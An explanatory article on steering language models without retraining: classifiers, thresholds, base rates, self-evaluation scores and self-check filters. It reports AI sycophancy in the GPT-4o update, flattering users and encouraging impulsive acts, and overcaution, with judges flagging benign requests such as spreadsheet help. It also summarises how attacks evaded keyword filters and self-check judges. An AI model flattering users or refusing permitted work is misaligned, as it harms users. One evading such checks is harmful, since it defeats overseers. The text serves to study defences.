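# Self-evaluation, external classifiers and prompt optimisation as ways to steer language models

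## Steering a language model without retraining it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Steering a model without retraining it means changing what reaches the user without changing the weights. One way is self-evaluation, in which the model judges an answer it has just written. Another is to use an external classifier, a separate program that labels or scores the request or the answer. A third is prompt optimisation, an automatic search for a prompt wording that produces better answers. All three serve a supervisory goal, which is a requirement that the people responsible for the model want its outputs to satisfy, such as a safety rule or a standard of quality.

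### How a model writes, and what training changes

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until a token comes up that marks the end. If $W_0$ is the prompt and $w_1, \dots, w_T$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

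$$P(w_{1:T}\mid W_0)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_{1:t-1},W_0)$$

Picking tokens is called decoding, and *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the common rules for it. Suppose the text so far is "The weather today is", and the model gives "sunny" a probability of 0.5, "cold" 0.3, "awful" 0.15 and everything else together 0.05. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, "sunny". Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and draws one of them at random; with k = 2, "sunny" comes up 62.5% of the time and "cold" 37.5%. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total; with p = 0.9, that set also includes "awful". A temperature setting sharpens or flattens the whole distribution; at a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "sunny" rises from 0.5 to about 0.69. When the software draws at random, the same prompt can give a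 good answer on one run and a bad one on the next, so it makes more sense to ask how often a model breaks a rule than whether it does.

Training-time supervision changes these probabilities by changing the weights. Once a model has been pre-trained on a large body of text, a developer usually fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, which makes similar answers more probable. Reinforcement learning often follows. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a loop in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer rates them using reward signals, and an update to the weights makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. When the ratings come from people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

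In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) took answers that reinforcement-trained models had written to competition mathematics problems and compared the next-token probabilities before and after training at every position. The difference was close to zero at more than 83% of positions under one training recipe and at more than 98% under another. Fine-tuning on example answers changed far more positions. The team then let the original model write and replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's, which progressively restored the gains in accuracy. The opposite swap removed them. These results are about mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and safety training may behave differently. Still, they make it plausible that a few token choices determine much of an answer, and therefore that a well-placed line in a prompt or a small change to one probability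 could have a large effect.

### Why not simply retrain?

"Most teams that deploy a language model cannot retrain it", according to *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip maker Intel. They pick a model from a catalogue and control only the prompt and the software around it. Teams that have the weights can fine-tune the model, but this requires computing power and labelled data, and it can overwrite knowledge from earlier training, as *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out.

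Speed is another reason to avoid retraining. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every user's message. On Monday it began going back to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours even though those weights already existed. A company that has to collect new examples and train on them will need longer, and it may need a rule about an election or a newly discovered fraud sooner than that.

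The same episode shows that training can cause failures, since OpenAI's early assessment was that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had contributed to the flattery. Training can also leave failures in place, because developers need specific examples of an attack to train a model to resist it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the result as a game of cat and mouse. Members of the public submitted over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models to one initiative.

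Adding a layer around a model is not guaranteed to help. Khan and colleagues wrapped six models in a set of prompt rules and an output check. The rate of unsafe responses fell significantly on the two weakest models, from 12.9% to 7.1% and from 10.2% to 3.6%, but did not change significantly on the other four.

### One request, followed through a system

Users rarely interact with a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Most steering happens in the system. A customer might, for example, tell their bank's assistant that they got a text message saying their account is locked, and ask what to do.

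Before the model writes anything, the bank's software places its system prompt in front of the message. The bank may have found the wording of that prompt by automatic search weeks earlier, or a rewriting program may rephrase the customer's question on the spot. If the bank runs the model itself, it can also use a soft prompt, a learned sequence of input vectors that need not correspond to any words. A classifier can also read the message at this point and let it through, block it or trigger a milder intervention. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers whose flags can add instructions to the system prompt of Anthropic's model Claude, for instance when a user may be trying to produce spam. In a narrow set of cases, a flag stops the response altogether.

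A classifier can score an answer while the model is still writing it, then either stop the generation or shift the next-token probabilities towards answers that score better. Shifting the probabilities usually requires access to them or to the model's internal activations, which rules this method out for many closed models, as Pan and colleagues note.

Once the answer is complete, a classifier can screen the full text. The system can also give the answer back to the model and ask whether it is correct or follows the bank's rules, then show it, request a revision or withhold it. Withholding answers with low confidence scores is called selective generation. Jie Ren and colleagues tested self-evaluation in this setting in 2023.

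Checking the request before the model answers saves the computation needed to write a bad answer, but the check has to predict what the answer would contain from the request alone. This is hard when, for example, a question about scam messages could come from a victim or a scammer. A check on the finished answer can use more information, but the customer either waits for it to finish or sees text that may then be withdrawn.

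Steering a language model without retraining it can still involve training another model. Jinhwa Kim and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to screen for safety. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, some prompted and some specially fine-tuned. The prompt rewriter in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 14,000 pairs of original and improved prompts. The steering component can therefore have the weaknesses of trained models, such as dependence on the examples in the data. Components that need no training can be fragile too. The wrapper that Khan and colleagues built recognised attacks with hand-written keyword patterns, and when they lightly disguised the wording, the share of attacks that the patterns caught dropped from 38.7% to 0.4%. Adding a step that cleaned up the text before matching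 raised it to 45.8%.

### Thresholds and error rates

Most classifiers give a score, not a verdict. The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags everything that scores above it. Two numbers then describe how the check performs:

$$\text{true positive rate}=\frac{\text{harmful items flagged}}{\text{all harmful items}},\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{\text{harmless items flagged}}{\text{all harmless items}}$$

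The true positive rate is also called recall. Lowering the threshold can raise the true and false positive rates but never reduce them, so an operator who lowers it to catch more harm normally gets more false alarms too. Over-refusal occurs when a false alarm blocks a harmless request or the model itself refuses one. XSTest, a widely used test for over-refusal, contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them.

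Researchers use the AUC (area under the curve) to compare scores without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score with a high AUC can still be used with a bad threshold. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, audited Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. The software firm ImproveIT Solutions commissioned and paid for the audit. On English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk score had an AUC of 1.000, yet the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful messages. A better threshold on the same score would have caught all of them in that test, with no false alarms.

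The false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless texts the tester chooses. Tuzhykov edited harmful messages just enough to make them harmless, and the service flagged 5.8% of them. It flagged none of 358 other harmless texts, which included educational texts, accounts of past incidents and unrelated everyday messages.

### When harm is rare

A filter with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the rest will flag 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

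| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are right, about 9%. This share is the filter's precision, and if π is the proportion of requests that are harmful, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

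with TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Catching all 1,000 harmful requests instead of 950 would barely move the precision. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%, roughly one false alarm in 1,050 harmless requests.

Real proportions can be even lower. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 0.01%, fewer than one in a hundred of the example filter's flags would be correct.

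Test sets hide the problem because they usually contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones. *Baszta* (2026), a study of safety classifiers for Polish, used one test set that was 43.7% harmful and another that was entirely harmful. It also cites precision on real user traffic, where a few percent of the input was harmful. Two guard models (classifiers built from language models to apply a written safety policy) had a precision of 11.4% and 31.6%, while a third, which raised far fewer alerts, reached 77.7%. The models' ranking on the test sets did not match their ranking on real traffic. Small test sets also make precision uncertain. Tuzhykov saw no false alarms on English text in three of the six categories, but each had only a little over 100 harmless cases, so a true false positive rate of 3.2% was still within the margin of error. At that rate, if 1% of messages were harmful,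 precision could be as low as about 20%.

Whether 9% is tolerable depends on what happens after a request is flagged. In the example, 1% of harmless requests are flagged. If a flag only adds a cautious sentence to the system prompt, those users may never notice. If it blocks the answer or suspends an account, nearly 10,000 people have reason to complain. If it sends the request to human reviewers, they will spend most of their day on false alarms and may stop taking flags seriously.

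### Safety goals and quality goals

For a standard of quality, the average is usually what counts, so a rewritten prompt that improves six answers in ten and slightly worsens the other four may well be worth having. *Low stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. Formally, the largest loss that one decision can cause, multiplied by the time it takes to retrain the system on what went wrong, must be small compared with everything at stake. On this reasoning, a prompt that an operator can correct overnight has some value of its own because it shortens the time during which mistakes accumulate, but it does not help with mistakes that nobody can undo.

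Many safety goals concern mistakes of that kind, for which an average is a poor guide. If a model fails catastrophically on one request in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 99% chance of missing the failure. Users also do not send random requests. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that some users may deliberately search for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour, and may put more resources into the search than the developer's own testers did. Even an unskilled attacker may succeed by trying repeatedly. If a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 gets through is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Attempts are seldom independent, since near-copies of a blocked request will probably fail too, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 20. Developers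 partly allow for repeated attempts when they report whether an attack succeeds within ten attempts instead of one.

A single behaviour can fall under both kinds of goal. OpenAI launched the sycophantic update to GPT-4o because its offline tests generally looked good and a small group of trial users seemed to like it, although some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update was an improvement when measured by average satisfaction. But flattery could seriously harm some users, and OpenAI's release process included no test for it. The company has since committed to treating problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for stopping a launch, even when average results are good.

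## Scoring answers with the model's own probabilities

Selective generation needs a confidence score for every answer. The score that takes the least extra computation combines the token probabilities the model already produces as it writes, but it works badly for free text. Asking the same model a second, much narrower question about its answer can work better, though not for every model or task.

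### Why the probability of a whole answer misleads

The product of an answer's token probabilities quickly becomes tiny, so researchers usually add logarithms instead. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ with $l$ tokens, the sequence likelihood is

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{l}\log p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},x)$$

No term in this sum is above zero, so extra tokens can only lower the total. Suppose that a wrong answer has three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and a correct answer has twelve tokens with a probability of 0.8 each. The wrong answer has a probability of 0.125 and the correct one only about 0.07, although the model gave a higher probability to every token of the correct one. Dividing by the length gives the length-normalised likelihood, which ranks these two answers the other way round:

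$$\log \bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l}\log p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},x)$$

This has a bias of its own, since an answer padded with predictable words gets a better average.

Neither formula accounts for paraphrase. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model asked to name the capital of France, which might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The model splits its probability among these wordings, so each can look unlikely even if nearly every answer it would give means Paris. A high probability can also reflect familiarity instead of truth. People often repeat popular misconceptions, and a model trained on their writing may give those misconceptions a high probability.

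### Why a single token can do better

Answer length and paraphrasing don't affect the score when the whole answer is one letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions with options labelled A, B, C and so on. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated, so when it gave options a probability of about 70%, about 70% of them were correct. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

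Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Pre-training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the token that comes next. If a model gives a probability of 70% to answers that are right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its penalty by lowering those probabilities, and long training should remove such easily fixed errors. The argument applies to base models, which have had only pre-training or something close to it, but not to models that developers have since trained to please people. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated, although setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

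Kadavath and colleagues applied single-token probabilities to free text by having the model write an answer, pasting it into a new prompt and asking whether it was true or false. They called the probability the model assigned to "True" P(True). For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more often than answers in general. But models had more trouble judging their own answers than answers written by people. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed close to 50%. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on short answers and less on long ones, such as computer code.

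When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

### Turning free text into a choice of letters

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, combined the multiple-choice and true-or-false formats into a method for scoring free text. In the version they call Sample and Select, the model writes several answers to the same question, one at a time. The software labels them A, B, C and so on, shows them to the model and asks for the letter of the best one. The probability the model gives each letter is the score of the matching answer.

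These scores have three weaknesses:

- **Position bias.** An answer's score can change when it moves from A to C. Averaging over every order removes the effect, but four answers have 24 possible orders.
- **Probability dispersion.** If three of the four answers are right, they share the probability, and each may get about a third. A single right answer among wrong ones could get nearly all of it. This does little harm when choosing within one question, but selective generation has to compare scores across questions.
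- **No right answer.** If all four answers are wrong, the model still has to pick a letter, and the winner can get a high score.

Ren and colleagues dealt with the last problem by adding "None of the above" to the list. The software never shows this option to the user. The higher the option's probability, the less confidence the software assigns to the chosen answer.

Their other version, Sample and Eval, gives the model one answer and a yes-or-no question about it. The score is the probability of "Yes", much like P(True), and does not depend on which other answers the model generated. For factual questions, the prompt was whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", and for summaries, whether the text was concise and comprehensive. An operator can therefore write a supervisory goal directly into the question.

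The hybrid method uses the letters to choose an answer $\hat y$ and then discards their scores. It asks the yes-or-no question about $\hat y$ alone and subtracts the probability of "None of the above":

$$s=p(\text{Yes}\mid x,\hat y)-p(\text{None of the above}\mid x,\{y_1,\dots,y_n\})$$

The table applies this to two questions, with invented numbers. The first asks for a country that borders France, and the model has written Spain, Italy, Belgium and Portugal. The second asks who was mayor of a small village in 1931, and the model has written four wrong names.

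| Question | A | B | C | D | None of the above | "Yes" for answer A | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border with France | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Village mayor | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The letter probabilities rank the wrong mayor (0.42) above Spain (0.31), because Spain shares its probability with two other correct answers. The gap would be wider without "None of the above". If the remaining letters kept their proportions, the mayor would get 0.70 and Spain 0.34. The hybrid score ranks Spain far above the mayor, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would answer the first question and abstain on the second.

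### What the 2023 experiments found

Ren and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Google's PaLM 2 Large and some on OpenAI's GPT-3. They sampled four answers per question at a temperature of 1.0 and removed duplicates. One test used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. In the other, TL;DR, the models summarised 1,000 Reddit posts.

Their main measure was calibration-AUC, the AUC for telling good answers from bad ones by their confidence scores. They report it as a percentage, so guessing gives 50. Despite its name, it measures ranking rather than calibration, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

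| Calibration-AUC | TruthfulQA, PaLM 2 | TruthfulQA, GPT-3 | TL;DR, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 39.8 | 40.5 | 49.8 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 50.1 | 42.1 | 53.2 |
| Sample and Select | 53.2 | 48.0 | 46.7 |
| Sample and Select with "None of the above" | 72.6 | not tested | 49.5 |
| Sample and Eval | 73.8 | 48.5 | 52.3 |
| Sample and Eval, showing the other answers | 68.8 | 51.4 | 55.2 |
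| Hybrid | 73.8 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| Hybrid with "None of the above" | 75.3 | not tested | 52.1 |

Self-evaluation clearly worked on TruthfulQA with PaLM 2. The full hybrid scored 75.3, while sequence likelihood scored 39.8, which is worse than guessing. Adding "None of the above" to Sample and Select raised its score from 53.2 to 72.6. This is consistent with the failure that Kadavath and colleagues saw, because their models had to choose "None of the above" when it was correct. Ren and colleagues only needed the option's probability to be higher on questions with bad answers than on questions with good ones, which can be true even if the model rarely chooses it.

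The hybrid method is more complex than Sample and Eval but scored only 1.5 points higher. Sample and Eval, which uses a plain yes-or-no question, scored 73.8, and the difference could be chance in a test of this size.

The other two columns of results are close to 50. The best GPT-3 score was 51.7, so withholding its least confident answers would have removed good and bad ones at nearly the same rate. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, which prevented Ren and colleagues from testing "None of the above" on GPT-3. On TL;DR they could test everything, and the full hybrid (52.1) did slightly worse than length-normalised likelihood (53.2), which needs no extra question. Correcting for position bias lowered the calibration-AUC of Sample and Select from 53.2 to 52.1 on TruthfulQA and from 46.7 to 43.9 on TL;DR.

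Unreliable labels may account for part of the weak TL;DR result. Automatic judges labelled the answers as good or bad. The TruthfulQA judge, a fine-tuned GPT-3, predicts human verdicts on truthfulness with 90–95% accuracy, but the reward model that judged the summaries predicts human ratings with only 71% accuracy. Random errors in the labels pull any AUC towards 50. As a rough guide, if 29% of the labels were wrong at random and good and bad summaries were equally common, a true AUC of 75 would be measured as about 60. The measured values are well below that, so label errors are probably not the whole explanation.

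A model can also use self-scores to choose the best of several answers without withholding any. This did help GPT-3, which gave a good answer to 72.2% of the TruthfulQA questions when choosing by letter, against 67.2% when choosing by likelihood. Self-scores can therefore help a model compare answers to one question even when they give almost no indication of which questions it got right. For PaLM 2, using the full hybrid instead of length-normalised likelihood raised accuracy from 52.8% to 58.1% on TruthfulQA, but only from 69.4% to 70.8% on TL;DR. The pattern on TruthfulQA was similar when PaLM 2 had first critiqued and revised its answers.

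Choosing by self-score can lower quality when the model is weaker. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Business Process Modeling* (Kourani, Berti and colleagues, 2024), two Google models each drafted four formal descriptions of each of 20 business processes, scored the drafts and picked one per process. Gemini 1.5 Pro's drafts averaged between 0.86 and 0.88 for quality, and its picks averaged 0.91. The cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash's drafts averaged between 0.73 and 0.75, but its picks averaged 0.72, and it missed the best draft in at least 16 of the 20 cases. Some systems choose with a separate reward model instead.

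### What abstaining buys and costs

Ren and colleagues use a selective generation curve to measure how well a score identifies answers to withhold. They sort the answers by confidence, withhold the lowest α percent and plot the accuracy of the rest. At α = 0 the curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy. As α increases, it rises if the score is informative and stays roughly flat if it is not. The area under this curve, selective-AUC, depends on both the starting accuracy and the rise, so an accurate model can do well on it even if its score is uninformative. Only PaLM 2's scores distinguished good answers from bad, but the GPT-3 hybrid had a selective-AUC of 58.5 and the full PaLM 2 hybrid 58.1, because GPT-3 started from a higher accuracy.

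Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested P(True) on five small open models with multiple-choice questions. In one test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model withheld half its answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions. When it withheld the answers with the lowest length-normalised likelihood, 36% of the rest were wrong. When it withheld those with the lowest P(True), 12% were wrong. P(True) had a smaller advantage over the summed likelihood of each option, which needs no second call to the model and gave an error rate of 15%. On TruthfulQA, the summed likelihood did better, with an error rate of 26% against 35% for P(True). TinyLlama, the smallest model, tended to give wrong answers a higher P(True) than correct ones on TruthfulQA, with an AUC of 0.363.

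Summed likelihood worked in Phalod, although it failed badly for Ren and colleagues. Phalod used it to compare a fixed list of options and converted the results into shares that add up to 1, which probably avoids much of the trouble with comparing free-text answers across questions.

The cost of abstaining is that some users get no answer, including some who would have got a correct one. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, make the trade explicit with a scoring rule. For a required confidence τ, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a mistake costs τ and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

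$$p(1-\tau)-(1-p)\tau=p-\tau$$

so the system should answer only when $p$ is greater than τ. At τ = 0.85 a mistake costs 0.85 and a correct answer earns just 0.15.

This rule needs calibrated probabilities, not just a good ranking. Terven and colleagues scored Qwen3-14B's answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions at τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85. With the raw P(True), the system answered 71.0% of the questions on average, got 35.7% of those wrong and did worse than if it had never answered. They then rescaled P(True) using 500 answers already known to be right or wrong. This left the AUC at 0.779 but improved the calibration. The system now answered 20.2% of the questions, with an error rate of 23.0%, and did slightly better than if it had never answered. At τ = 0.85 it showed only two answers out of 2,000.

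Training a separate selector on 8,000 labelled answers helped more. The selector was added to the model that wrote the answers, which itself stayed unchanged. The system now answered 30.9% of the questions and got 14.5% of those wrong. But on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, 43.0% of its answers were wrong by automatic matching, and it again scored worse than if it had never answered. Automatic matching sometimes rejected correct answers, but a partial human review did not establish a benefit on NQ-Open either. A threshold set on one kind of question may not hold for another.

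Self-evaluation also adds computing time, which Ren and colleagues put at one extra pass through the model, or two for the hybrid. Each pass needs to produce only one token, but the model has to process the question and the answers again. Generating four answers also takes extra computing time. The method needs token probabilities, which OpenAI's interface did not supply for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 at the time.

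Some models already abstain roughly according to their confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a 2026 study of GPT-4o, found that when the model had no explicit threshold to follow, its rescaled token probability predicted when it would decline to answer. The effect was about ten times as large as that of alternatives such as question difficulty.

### Confidence in models trained for conversation

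Most people use models trained further after pre-training, which tends to make the scores less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and conversational versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Training models to follow instructions increased this error by 13 percentage points on average, and the chat format, which marks who wrote each part of the conversation, added almost 3 more.

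The base models that Kadavath and colleagues studied had no explicit way to distinguish their own text from anyone else's, but the chat format marks who wrote each message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers, sometimes as the assistant's own reply and sometimes as part of the user's message. P(True) was on average 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's reply. The difference was 27 points when the models rated their confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high". Moving the answer into the user's message before asking about it is therefore a simple correction that needs no retraining, but it narrows the gap to base models without closing it.

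Another approach is to measure how often a model gives answers with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models they tested were well calibrated on this measure when they answered directly. Models trained on human preferences were often poorly calibrated, and step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on mathematics even in base models. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect problems on TruthfulQA, where a model may repeat a misconception 50 times. Sampling 50 answers per question takes too much compute for many uses.

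Whether reinforcement learning harms calibration depends partly on what the trained model is compared with. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning are better calibrated than counterparts given only supervised fine-tuning. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a base model with rewards only for correct answers. Its average calibration error on six kinds of question outside the training data rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

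Damani and colleagues then changed the reward. The model had to state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer, and it received

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with full confidence costs 1 point, while the same answer given with zero confidence costs nothing. On average the model earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of success. On questions like those in training, calibration error was 0.03, against 0.37 with the ordinary reward, and accuracy was almost the same. On the six other kinds it was 0.21. Even on the familiar questions the AUC was only 0.69, so the model's confidence was right on average but separated correct from incorrect answers only moderately well.

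This is training-time supervision, and work on it continues. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model states during its reasoning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains on agreement between sampled answers, because stated confidence varies even among answers that mean the same thing. People who can only write prompts can use the approach in *I-CALM* (2026), which has the model abstain based on the confidence it states in its answer and doesn't need token probabilities.

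### Predicting what a judge will say

Many supervisory goals have no answer key. For example, a bank may want helpful and coherent replies, and often pays for another language model to grade them. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict such grades for its own answers in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*. After seeing a few examples of the format, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, answered open-ended requests and predicted the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 would give its answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

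Without training for the task, the model scored between 0.50 and 0.70 on three sets of requests. The measure is $(1-\text{MAE}/9)^2$, where MAE is the average distance between the predicted and actual scores, so the predictions were off by roughly 1.5 to 2.6 points on average. On a fourth set, the judge's score was among the model's five most probable digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

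Zhang and colleagues conclude that pre-training already supplies much of the ability to predict a judge. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because judges use some scores much more than others, and a model that always predicted the most common scores could also do fairly well. The untrained model was better at predicting middling scores than very high or very low ones, and an operator deciding what to withhold cares most about the very low ones.

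Training on 160 examples, which does change the weights, raised the result on the fourth set from 0.63 to 0.73 and improved predictions at both ends of the scale. The improvement held with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judges, and when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They ran each version only once and did not compare the predictions with human ratings. They also left open how well the predicted scores would work for choosing among answers or passing hard requests to a stronger model.

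## Asking the model to check and revise its own output

A system can use a model's judgement of its own work to withhold answers with low scores. It can also ask the model whether its answer breaks a rule and block the answer if it does, or ask what is wrong with the answer and have the model rewrite it. The last two methods don't need training or access to token probabilities, so anyone who can send a prompt can use them. But both depend on the model detecting faults in text it has just written, and models are often bad at this.

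### Blocking answers that the model judges harmful

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) tested a simple way to block harmful responses. The software withholds the model's response and pastes it into a new prompt, with a yes-or-no question about whether the text contains harmful content. A second copy of the model, or a different model, answers the question. If the answer is yes, the user doesn't see the response.

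Phute and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They collected 50 harmful and 50 benign responses from each model, then had each model judge all 200 responses. They tried putting the question before the response and after it.

| Judge | Writer | Harmful text flagged, question before | Harmful text flagged, question after | Benign text flagged, question before | Benign text flagged, question after |
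|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% | 98% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 38% |

Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own benign responses as harmful when the question about harm came before the text, and 9% when it came after. It flagged a response to a request for steps to open a spreadsheet when the question came first. Phute and colleagues think that asking about harm first primes the model to be overcautious.

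A test with 50 responses of each kind is large enough to detect a difference as big as that between 42% and 9%, but too small to show that an error rate is low. Zero false alarms out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 7%, and one missed response out of 50 with a true miss rate of about 10%. Phute and colleagues nevertheless describe the success rate of attacks as "virtually 0". The harmful Llama 2 responses were also easy cases, because the researchers hand-picked explicitly harmful ones. Some responses also seem to be missing from the count, since no whole number of responses out of 50 gives 9%.

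Even if the figures are right, a false positive rate of 9% is high for a filter applied to every response. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

The results also give no sign that a model is better at judging its own text. GPT-3.5 made one or two errors on its own responses and none on Llama 2's. The choice of judge mattered much more here than whether the judge had written the text.

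In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The judge read the request, the answer or both, and was often a different model from the one that wrote the answer. Attacks on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, succeeded 95% of the time without a judge and almost never with one. Judges with no special training for the task did better against these attacks than several commercial moderation services and a purpose-trained guard model. However, Brown and colleagues counted every answer without typical refusal words as a successful attack, which is a crude measure of harm.

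The four chat models that served as judges flagged at most 2% of plain harmless requests. When Brown and colleagues added text of the kind used in the attacks to the same requests, GPT-4 flagged 68% of them and the other three models flagged all of them. The judges may therefore have been reacting partly to how odd the text looked. Brown and colleagues also designed attacks against both writer and judge. Up to 59% of these succeeded with Vicuna in both roles and up to 10% with GPT-4 as the judge, both still well below 95%.

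In *Defend LLMs Through Self-Consciousness*, Huang and Nonato de Paula (2025) use a single prompt that tells the model to answer the question, rate the harmfulness of its answer from 0 to 10, and replace the answer with a refusal if the rating is above 0. They tested seven open models with about 7 billion parameters each. On one set of harmful prompts, the share that Mistral blocked rose from 29% to 100%. On a harder set, Falcon's share rose only from 12% to 37%. Asking for five answers and refusing if any of them looked harmful usually helped, but it lowered Zephyr's share on the harder set from 80% to 66%. Such a strict threshold could also make models refuse harmless prompts, but the test contained none, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

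### Drafting, criticising and rewriting

A veto leaves the user with nothing, while a revision may turn a poor answer into a good one. In Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, the same model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, up to four times. If $x$ is the request, $y_t$ the current draft and $M$ the model, the criticism is $f_t=M(p_{\text{feedback}},x,y_t)$ and the next draft is

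$$y_{t+1}=M(p_{\text{refine}},x,y_0,f_0,\dots,y_t,f_t)$$

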